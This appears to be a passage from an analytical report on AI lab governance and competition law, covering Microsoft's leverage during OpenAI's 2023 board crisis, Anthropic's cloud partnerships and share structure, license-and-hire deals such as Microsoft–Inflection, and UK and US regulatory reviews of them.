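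The board also explained itself badly. It told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nadella testified that he never got a more specific reason and described the board's handling of the affair as "amateur city". According to Fortune (2023), Shear wrote on Monday that the board had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety", but this didn't tell employees what the reason was. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a board that came to distrust Altman but couldn't persuade executives and employees that he should go.

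Toner put part of the blame on Murati, whose complaints about Altman had helped to convince the directors. Murati didn't tell her team this and gave the decision little support. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner testified, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had defended the firing on Friday with evidence, a good part of the staff might have stayed, and Microsoft could have hired only a fraction of the lab. This is the strongest alternative to explaining the outcome by Microsoft's power, but it is incomplete. A board that has lost an argument with its staff can often wait for tempers to cool, whereas OpenAI's directors had to decide while Microsoft was holding jobs open for their employees.

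Thompson argued that the directors "ultimately had no leverage" because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing. He also noted that Microsoft had not yet paid out much of the money it had promised. Even if the staff had been loyal to the board, OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's goodwill to train its next model.

The CMA opened its inquiry because of Microsoft's "potentially important role" in Altman's return, and examined three possible sources of influence: investment and governance, computing, and intellectual property. When it decided in March 2025 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, it gave particular weight to the lab's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing. But it was judging the partnership as it stood in 2025. During the crisis, Nadella publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI under Murati and then under Shear. The directors may have worried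 about losing access to Microsoft's computers even without a threat, but Toner's reported testimony is about the job offer.

### Would the same have happened without the license?

Suppose Microsoft had supplied the computing and offered the jobs, but had been allowed to use OpenAI's models only through an API. The weights would still have been on Microsoft's servers, but Microsoft would have had no right to give them to Altman's new team. The team would have had to train a replacement for GPT-4 from scratch, which would probably have taken many months. OpenAI could also have sued if its former employees used its secret methods. With the license, Microsoft could at least argue that it was already entitled to much of that knowledge.

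Without a license, Microsoft's own products would have been in danger too, because Copilot and the Bing chatbot might have stopped working if the lab had collapsed. Microsoft did have a license, and Nadella still testified that a mass departure would have been "very bad for OpenAI and for Microsoft." It would have been far worse without one, so the directors could have bargained harder. They might have obtained a board more independent of Altman, or a longer period under an interim chief executive. But a more frightened Microsoft might also have pushed even harder to get Altman back.

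Altman would probably have returned in either case. The revolt began before Microsoft's offer, and Sutskever feared for OpenAI's survival, which depended on its staff whether or not anyone else could run its models. The order of events also suggests that Microsoft's job offers were a more immediate cause than its license. Microsoft had held the license all along, and Nadella drew attention to it on Friday, but the board still resisted its investors all weekend. It gave way within two days of the hiring announcement. The timing isn't proof, because the employees' letter appeared at almost the same time as the offer. Altman had also known about the planned subsidiary since Saturday evening and could have told the directors about it.

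The license may have mattered most because it made the offer worth the money to Microsoft. Nadella said he made the offer mainly to keep OpenAI's people from starting a new company or joining a competitor, and he might have made it without a license. But $25 billion is a lot to pay for researchers who would have to start again without a model. Since Microsoft already had the models, they could have resumed work on them within weeks.

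If so, a narrower license would have helped the board less than a promise by Microsoft not to recruit OpenAI's staff. Companies that work closely together sometimes make such promises, although California courts are often reluctant to enforce them. Even an enforceable promise would have left employees free to join Google or a new company started by Altman. But they would not have had OpenAI's weights there, so the nonprofit would have kept more control over the technology it had built.

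## Does having several partners leave a lab freer than having one?

In November 2023 one company, Microsoft, supplied OpenAI's computing, held a license to its models and was offering jobs to its staff. OpenAI's directors might have had more freedom to act if several companies had shared those roles. By the end of 2023, Google and Amazon were both already funding Anthropic and renting it servers. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for much longer, then added other suppliers and, in 2026, ended Microsoft's exclusive license.

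### Anthropic's partnerships

Businesses can use Claude through Anthropic's API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. No partner is known to hold an exclusive license to it. In a 2026 funding announcement republished by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic called Claude the first frontier model available on all three platforms. It also called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner", so Amazon has a larger role than Google or Microsoft.

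By the end of 2024, Amazon had agreed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic. In April 2026 it invested another $5 billion and agreed to add up to $20 billion if milestones were met, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) put Amazon's total at $18 billion by October. This is consistent with *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), for which Zinner read Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering (IPO) and found that up to $15 billion was still available. Anthropic can draw that money in steps of $5 billion as it meets milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon.

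Part of Google's investment in Anthropic depends on Anthropic's sales. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares in the spring of 2026. According to Zinner, it also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through 2030, although reports in April had put that figure at $30 billion. Google can defer part of the money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months misses certain targets. Anthropic told investors that it had exceeded them in the past.

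Anthropic completed its IPO on November 20, 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that seven companies bought another $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside it: Google, Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Micron, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through other companies. Google paid about $10 billion, which halved the amount Anthropic could still request from it. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales, nearly ten times what Microsoft had paid into OpenAI in seven years.

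### Shares without votes

After the IPO, Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4%. Neither can vote those shares on ordinary matters, because Anthropic has five classes of stock and gives its business partners a non-voting class.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
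| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

Shareholders elect the other three directors in the general vote. The founders' single share outweighs all the Class A shares combined, so an investor who bought every share on the market could not elect even one director against the founders' wishes. If the founders can't reach a majority, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90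 days.

The trust exists to help Anthropic balance profit against its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". In October the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, so Amazon and Google have no formal way to appoint one. They could still suggest names, as Microsoft's executives did when Altman consulted them about OpenAI's board in 2023.

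A partner also can't gain votes by buying more Class N shares. If it sells the shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally turn into Class A shares, which give the buyer votes. But Class A never has more than 49.9% of the general vote.

Anthropic's investment agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own limit. Fortune (2026) reported that in April more than half the value of Amazon's holding was in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The 12% limit had kept some older notes from converting. Amazon's 14.6% stake after the IPO suggests that it has since waived the limit. A limit that the investor can waive doesn't protect the lab, and Amazon's may have existed mainly for Amazon's benefit, for example to avoid a merger review.

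Microsoft, however, had no votes at OpenAI and could still block the lab's restructuring through its contractual right of approval. Amazon or Google may have a comparable right at Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed, including Google's revenue targets. The suppliers do have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw their money and what happens if it misses a payment but, as Zinner notes, this doesn't show that anyone has used those rights to pressure the lab.

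### Amazon's deal with OpenAI

OpenAI began using Google's cloud for some of its computing in 2025, but its deal with Amazon, announced on February 27, 2026, was a bigger challenge to Microsoft. Amazon planned to invest up to $50 billion, $15 billion at once and the rest after OpenAI met certain conditions. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI would buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

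Amazon became the exclusive outside distributor of the Frontier agent platform. It also got to sell a planned "stateful" service on Bedrock, which would let agents built on OpenAI's models keep track of their earlier work between requests.

The word "stateful" probably had a legal purpose as well as a technical one. Microsoft still had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's stateless API, which treats each request separately. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement the same day that any stateless calls arising from the work with Amazon would run on Azure. OpenAI would also keep hosting Frontier on Azure, so Amazon would be selling a product that ran on a competitor's servers.

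These terms were open to dispute because a stateful service has to send requests to an underlying model, and Microsoft's lawyers could describe each request as a stateless call. On that reading, Amazon could provide the memory, but Azure would have to run the model. Microsoft reportedly thought Amazon's plans might break the Azure contract. Foley wrote that the company "made some noises" about disputing the deal but took no legal action.

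The amended agreement of April 27 ended Microsoft's exclusive license and let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft kept a head start, because OpenAI agreed that its products would "ship first on Azure" unless Microsoft could not support them and chose not to. The announcement doesn't give its length. A few days would matter little to Amazon, but several months would be a large part of a model's useful life.

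Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Therefore, either OpenAI met the remaining conditions or Amazon waived them.

Microsoft paid $11.9 billion for a stake that is now about a quarter of OpenAI, along with a broad license and years of exclusivity. Amazon paid four times as much for a stake about a fifth as large. It also got rights to distribute certain products, but no known license to OpenAI's research methods. Most of the difference reflects how much OpenAI had grown since Microsoft backed it. But by 2026 OpenAI could also turn to other suppliers, so it had less need to offer Amazon the kind of rights it had once given Microsoft.

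OpenAI had to make concessions to Microsoft to gain more freedom to work with other partners. It committed to spend $250 billion on Azure in the agreement that ended Microsoft's right of first refusal, and it still owes Microsoft a share of its revenue. According to the February statement, that share "has always included" revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud companies. If that definition still applies, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $200 million on $1 billion of revenue from sales through Amazon, at the reported 20% rate. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic never granted this kind of exclusivity, so it didn't have to make concessions to end it.

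### What it costs to leave

A lab with several suppliers can leave one only if the others can take over that supplier's work. The model's weights are easy to move, but the software that runs them efficiently is harder to move because engineers write parts of it for a particular kind of chip. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Nvidia's GPUs, and has to write and test code for each. In August 2025 some users received worse answers from Claude, and Anthropic later said the causes included a configuration error on its TPU servers and a fault in the compiler that translates code for those chips.

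This extra work lets Anthropic shift some jobs from one supplier to another, as long as the other has spare chips. Moving is easier with Nvidia's chips, because many cloud companies rent them out and a lab can reuse most of its code. Trainium is available only from Amazon, so as OpenAI uses more of it, OpenAI becomes less dependent on Microsoft but more dependent on Amazon.

Customers are also hard to move. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. That was about $7.8 billion. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock may have connected it to data, security settings and billing already on Amazon's cloud. If Claude left Bedrock after a dispute between Anthropic and Amazon, the bank might find it easier to choose another model on Bedrock than to use Claude elsewhere.

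The contracts would make leaving even more expensive. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments to the three big cloud companies, taken from the amended filing dated November 2. Zinner describes the contract with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business.

| Supplier | What Anthropic agreed to spend | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
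| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | The same, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after fixed periods that end in early 2027 |

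Anthropic owes the first three minimums whether or not it uses the computing. If it moved all its work off Google's cloud in April 2028, it would still owe Google about $88 billion, assuming the minimum is spread evenly over the contract, and it would also have to pay another provider for replacement computing. A disagreement over safety wouldn't release Anthropic from this obligation unless Google had also broken the contract.

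The SpaceXAI contract is much looser. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If SpaceXAI did so, Anthropic would have to replace capacity for which it expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month. A lab that wants to be able to leave at short notice may have to accept that its supplier can do the same.

### Bills that must be met from sales

Anthropic has made large spending commitments even though it spreads its computing among several companies. By November 2026 it had signed about $895 billion in compute and infrastructure commitments, 31% of which came from the three cloud minimums. Leases involving Broadcom account for another $161.2 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) uses a narrower count of signed computing contracts, which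 comes to $671.5 billion for Anthropic and $730.4 billion for OpenAI. On that count, Anthropic, which spread its business early, has committed nearly as much as OpenAI, which began with a single partner.

AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and none of OpenAI's. But most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so OpenAI may not be freer to leave.

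Anthropic can meet its commitments for now. Its spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). It rose to 58% in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent $9.9 billion and took in $17.0 billion. About $70 billion of commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of that quarter, and the IPO nearly doubled that amount.

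Anthropic will have to get most of the money from customers over the following years. It wrote in the filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of those customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign contracts for several years with a fixed minimum.

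If a lab in this position held back a model for six months because it looked dangerous, it would lose sales while still owing the minimum payments. In Anthropic's case, Google could also defer some of its funding if revenue fell below the targets. Broadcom might help for a while, since it has agreed to take up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent for its chips. But those notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt.

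A lab that can't pay its suppliers might find it easier to negotiate with a single large one. Microsoft depends on OpenAI for so much of its AI revenue that it has a strong reason to ease the terms if OpenAI can't pay. If a lab has several suppliers, each may prefer to wait for another to ease its terms.

### Partners that are also rivals

Having several suppliers should improve a lab's bargaining position if they have spare computing capacity and compete for its business. But computing has been scarce, and Anthropic "scrambled" for capacity after unexpected demand for its coding tools, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. A lab that needs capacity quickly has a hard time refusing long contracts, even if it is negotiating with several suppliers.

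In its search for capacity, Anthropic also turned to its competitors. According to Bishop (2026), in *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*, Anthropic is due to spend more on Google's chips and SpaceX than on Amazon or Microsoft. Google sells Gemini, SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, and Amazon and Microsoft have models of their own. Once its contract allows, each could stop renting servers to Anthropic and use them for its own models.

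The partners have spread their risks too. Amazon and Microsoft each own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and sell both labs' models. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, said Microsoft can now choose among several labs' models, so OpenAI's have to outperform the others to get a place on a cloud platform. When Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive partner, it had more reason to promote OpenAI's models even if a competitor's were slightly better.

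However, ruining customers of this size would be expensive for suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion of computing contracts that AIStockWire counts, including all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion, which comes from OpenAI. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $190.4 billion in June 2026, so it would lose a great deal by driving the lab into bankruptcy. It could still press Anthropic for better terms.

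Having several partners helps a lab more against a demand from one of them than against a threat to them all. In Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with the lab covered its big cloud partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the department. If they had obeyed it fully, having three cloud partners would have helped Anthropic no more than having one. They did not abandon the lab, and by the end of April Amazon and Google had agreed to invest billions more. If Amazon alone had insisted that Anthropic loosen its usage policy, the lab could have refused and moved some of its work to Google. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to rent chips anywhere else.

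## Can a license amount to a takeover?

If OpenAI's directors had not reinstated Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, which already had a license to the lab's models, might have hired most of its staff without buying the company. Four months later, Microsoft licensed the models of Inflection AI, a smaller lab, and hired most of its staff, with the company's agreement. Amazon, Google and Nvidia have since made similar deals.

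### How a license-and-hire deal works

In an ordinary takeover, the buyer pays shareholders for their shares and gets the whole company, including its debts and legal duties. In a license-and-hire deal, the buyer pays the company for a license, usually non-exclusive, and offers jobs to the founders and many of the staff. The company can pass the fee on to its investors by paying a dividend or buying back their shares. The people who move get new pay packages from the buyer. The company still owns its technology and can license it to others, but it has lost many of the people who knew how to improve it.

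The license is useful even if the buyer never runs the company's models. Engineers who change jobs can take their general skills with them, but not their old employer's trade secrets, and the two are often hard to tell apart. Microsoft told the CMA, the UK's competition regulator, that it licensed Inflection's technology so that the people it hired could use their know-how without the risk of a lawsuit. A non-exclusive license is enough for that purpose.

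Licensing a lab's models and hiring its staff, instead of buying the lab, may keep the deal out of merger review. Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the government before a large purchase of shares or assets, and then wait. An exclusive license that shuts out even the owner can count as buying an asset. A non-exclusive license generally doesn't, and neither does hiring people. A company can therefore pay $650 million for a non-exclusive license and a team without notifying the government, when it would normally have to wait for clearance to buy the same business at the same price. The government can still investigate afterwards, but returning the staff to their old employer would be very hard.

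### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Its main product was Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a friendly companion. In 2023 investors put $1.3 billion into the company at a valuation of $4 billion, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*. Microsoft was an investor and had also given Inflection a line of credit.

On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run its consumer AI business and Simonyan as that division's chief scientist. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) compared the deal to an "acqui-hire", in which a company buys a start-up mainly for its people, although Microsoft did not buy Inflection.

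Microsoft paid $620 million of the reported $650 million for the license and about $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) blacks out the sums but describes the agreements. The license covered Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of signing. In the waiver, Inflection and its shareholders gave up their claims against Microsoft. Microsoft also enlarged the line of credit, removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it, and acquired access to computing clusters. The full cost, including the new employees' pay, was therefore higher than $650 million.

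Some of the license fee went to investors. Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024) reported that the venture capital firms Greylock and Dragoneer, and some others, would get back 1.5 times what they had invested. At that rate, the $620 million fee would cover about $413 million of investment, less than a third of what Inflection had raised in 2023 alone. The other investors must have received less, been paid from Inflection's remaining cash, or kept a stake in what was left of the company. Hoffman had an interest on every side of the deal, as a co-founder of Inflection, a partner at Greylock and a director of Microsoft.

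Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement and turned from consumers to businesses. It planned to sell access to its latest model, Inflection 2.5, through an API and on Azure. It had little use for all the computing it had reserved, and Daily Maverick reported that it was trying to offload some and wanted a partial refund from CoreWeave, its cloud provider. It also needed help from employees who had just left, and Microsoft agreed to lend it a team of them for a transition period. In August 2024 Inflection limited how many messages free users could send to Pi, and let them export their conversations in case they wanted to move to another chatbot.

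Inflection was a public benefit corporation, the form that OpenAI's business took in 2025. Its legal duty to pursue a public benefit stayed with the company when its staff left. Microsoft is an ordinary corporation, and nothing in the published description of the deal required it to take on Inflection's purpose. Suleyman's team could keep building companionable AI if Microsoft wanted it to, but Microsoft had no legal duty to consider that purpose alongside profit.

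### Adept, Character.AI, Windsurf and Groq

The buyers in four later deals also took a license and the founders. The prices in the table come from press reports.

| Deal | Price | License | Staff who moved | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | Technology for AI agents, including models and some data | The chief executive, other founders and much of the team | Adept continued with a small staff and gave up its plan to build general-purpose models |
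| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Language model technology | Both founders and about 30 researchers, out of some 130 staff | Character.AI kept its chatbot app but relied more on other developers' models |
| Google–Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Some of its coding technology | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others | Cognition, another AI coding company, bought the rest within days |
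| Nvidia–Groq, December 2025 | About $20 billion | Chip technology for running models | The founder, the president and most of the staff | Groq continued as a cloud service under a new chief executive |

Groq licensed chip designs and related software, not AI models. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, and Groq was a small competitor with a different design, so the deal raises a more traditional antitrust question about a dominant company and its rival. A chip design also keeps its value longer than a model does, which may help explain the price. Investors had valued all of Groq at $6.9 billion only three months before the deal.

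Not everyone at a licensed company shares in the money. Many of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees reportedly stood to get nothing from Google's payment, until Cognition bought the company and gave them a share of the proceeds. A normal sale pays employees with vested shares along with the other shareholders, but a license-and-hire deal gives the company and the buyer more freedom to decide who gets paid.

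OpenAI had planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. The purchase reportedly fell through partly because Microsoft's license to OpenAI's intellectual property might have extended to Windsurf's, and Microsoft competes with Windsurf through GitHub Copilot. If the reports are right, the broad license to Microsoft made OpenAI a less attractive buyer, and Google instead got Windsurf's people through a much narrower license.

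### What counts as a takeover in the UK

The CMA reviewed the Inflection deal under a law that covers businesses coming under common control as well as common ownership, so two businesses can merge without either buying shares in the other. The law sets out three levels of control. The lowest, material influence, lets one company affect another's commercial policy, for example by vetoing some of its plans. The next, de facto control, lets it decide that policy in practice. The highest, a controlling interest, gives it outright legal control. The CMA can review a deal that gives a company any of the three, or that moves it from one level to the next.

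In the Inflection case, the CMA first had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired a business. UK law treats a business as a set of activities, so part of a company can be one, but "bare assets" such as desks or servers don't count. The CMA asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by hiring people and buying technology separately, and whether the extra value came from these people having already worked together with this technology.

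Microsoft argued that it had hired people on the open market. Each employee chose individually whether to accept an offer, and no offer depended on how many others accepted. Microsoft also argued that Inflection still owned its products and decided their future, citing the August changes to Pi as evidence.

The CMA was not persuaded. It found that Microsoft had paid for the waiver before making the offers, which made the hiring part of a single plan. It also found that a model or chatbot soon becomes obsolete without people to develop it, so the team was the core of the business. Microsoft had gained a group that shared projects and ways of working and could start on Microsoft's products immediately. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have counted as a business even without the license, so on this view the license only made the takeover more complete.

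To review the merger, the CMA also had to show that the deal was large enough. The law then required the target to have more than £70 million of UK sales, or the two businesses together to supply at least a quarter of some product in the UK. Inflection's sales were too low. For the second test, the CMA counted UK web visits to chatbots in February 2024 and treated ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. That gave a combined share of 60% to 70%, of which Inflection's chatbot, Pi, supplied at most five percentage points. ChatGPT presumably accounted for most of the rest, so Microsoft's influence over OpenAI helped bring its deal with Inflection under review.

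In September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal, deciding that Microsoft had in effect acquired most of Inflection's development work but that this did not significantly reduce competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users in the UK and had struggled to keep them. Inflection advertised Pi's emotional intelligence more than any other quality, but competitors did not see it as much of a threat and thought they could copy it if customers wanted it.

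### The UK's decisions on partnerships

The other four UK decisions concerned partnerships in which the lab kept its staff.

| Partnership | Decision | License or distribution | Computing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | Non-exclusive | Microsoft supplied a modest share | No material influence |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Non-exclusive | Amazon was the main supplier | Too small to review, so influence left undecided |
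| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | Non-exclusive | Google was one of several suppliers | No material influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Exclusive, with exceptions | Microsoft was the main supplier | Material influence since 2019, but not de facto control |

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) set out how a contract alone might give a partner material influence. Supplying a lab's computing power could be enough if it made the lab so dependent that the supplier could affect its commercial decisions. An agreement to distribute the lab's models could also be enough. Exclusivity or limits on how the lab could sell its own technology would make material influence more likely.

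Microsoft had invested only €15 million in Mistral, in bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the company. Mistral bought most of its computing elsewhere, sold its models through other platforms and did not need Microsoft's consent to do so. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* asked how such a small deal could have had a reasonable chance of needing an in-depth investigation, and called the CMA's test very broad. Weil, a law firm, pointed out that the CMA had been testing the limits of material influence for several years, mostly with minority shareholdings, and that the AI partnerships let it consider contracts as well. The CMA used this broad test cautiously. In these four decisions, it found material influence only over OpenAI, and Microsoft had already conceded the point.

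Amazon had more rights at Anthropic than Microsoft had at Mistral. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) lists a $4 billion investment, a non-exclusive license to use Claude in Amazon's own services, and a right to consult with Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Amazon was also entitled to hear first about any possible change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer. This right did not let Amazon stop a sale, but it might deter other bidders, who would expect Amazon to beat any price worth paying. The CMA never decided whether these terms gave Amazon material influence, because Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were both too low for the CMA to review the deal. Anthropic's sales have grown so much since 2024 that the same deal might now be large enough to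 review.

The Google case addressed the question that the Amazon case had left open. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google's shares carried no votes and that other investors had the same or similar rights to be consulted. Anthropic appeared to have arranged its suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between the companies, mostly about technical matters, but no sign that Anthropic gave way to Google on commercial policy. The CMA learned of Google's consultation rights only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon, although the first version of the agreement dated from October 2022. A regulator can easily miss this kind of influence because the rights are recorded in private letters rather than in a share register.

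Microsoft's position at OpenAI was much stronger. Microsoft had an exclusive license, and OpenAI had depended on it for all its computing for years. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control of computing to put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that this had affected OpenAI's ability to work with companies on other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company used OpenAI's ordinary API instead.

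The CMA still decided that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had found new investors and suppliers, and it had made a deal with Apple. The CMA judged that Microsoft had influenced the crisis of November 2023 but had not driven it, though it added that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. It described Microsoft's material influence as "high", but UK law doesn't treat a move from low to high influence as a new merger, so only a move to de facto control would have counted.

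The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal becomes public. It didn't investigate when Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI in 2019, because the AI industry was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft told the CMA about its new $10 billion agreement, and the CMA again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft's level of control had probably not changed since 2019. A partner that gains influence over a small lab may therefore never face a review, even if the lab becomes one of the most important companies in the world.

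### The US position

The US government has been slower to decide what these deals are. When the FTC published its staff study of the partnerships in January 2025, two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publication but objected to the section on how the partnerships might affect competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of only three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and told readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He thought heavy regulation could stifle the AI industry or drive it abroad, but he also wanted the FTC to prevent big technology companies from controlling AI developers "in order to blunt any potential competitive threats".

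Holyoak (2025) agreed with him in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, and was also concerned about whether contracts between cloud companies and labs might restrict what ordinary users can say. A lab would use the same kind of contract terms to make a licensee keep its safety rules. A contract that requires a partner to filter dangerous requests could also require it to filter political opinions, and users would probably never see the clause.

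Three days after these statements, Ferguson became the FTC's chairman. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Troutman, called the study's significance uncertain because the Trump administration's emphasis on AI innovation seemed to be changing the agency's priorities. But regulators remained interested in license-and-hire deals. The FTC had begun looking into Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024, and the Justice Department reportedly examined Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025. In January 2026 Ferguson said in an interview that the FTC would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review. None of these inquiries is known to have led to a lawsuit.

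Hoppe (2026), a lawyer advising companies in *Can Your Deal Withstand Heightened FTC and DOJ “Killer Acquisition” Scrutiny?*, reported in December that US regulators increasingly see big companies' purchases of AI start-ups as possible "killer acquisitions", meant to neutralize a competitor. Hoppe explained that many such purchases had escaped notice because they were too small to report. License-and-hire deals also escape, but most are far above the reporting threshold, so lowering it would not catch them. Congress or the agencies would have to treat a license combined with mass hiring as a purchase, much as the CMA did.

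### What moves with the staff

Defenders of these deals can point out that Inflection had raised $1.3 billion for a chatbot with few users and would have needed much more to keep up with OpenAI. Microsoft's money gave some investors a profit, gave the engineers the resources to continue, and left a smaller company with a chance to find business customers. Investors who expect to get their money back from a failed start-up are also more willing to fund the next one. The CMA's finding that Pi put little pressure on its rivals supports this defense for Inflection. The defense is weaker for Character.AI, which had millions of users, and weaker still for Groq, whose technology went to the market leader.

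Apart from any effect on competition, a license deal can weaken safety commitments, because a lab's mission commitments bind only the company that made them. When Suleyman's team left, Inflection's public-benefit duty stayed with Inflection, as did any promise it had made about testing or releasing models, but the company no longer had the people to build frontier models. The practical loss may have been small in this case, because Microsoft and Inflection had both signed the same voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. The loss would be greater if a lab had stricter rules than its buyer.

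An ordinary takeover would not necessarily have protected Inflection's purpose either. As the only shareholder of a public benefit corporation, Microsoft could have voted to turn it into an ordinary company, but it would have had to do so openly. In a license-and-hire deal, nobody has to abolish the mission, because the old company formally keeps it.

In principle, the directors of a public benefit corporation must consider its public purpose before they agree to such a deal. But in Delaware, where many of these companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares. At Inflection, the shareholders had waived their claims against Microsoft over the hiring, and some were about to make a 50% profit. Inflection's users and staff might have cared most about its mission, but the users had no right to sue and the staff were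 leaving for Microsoft.

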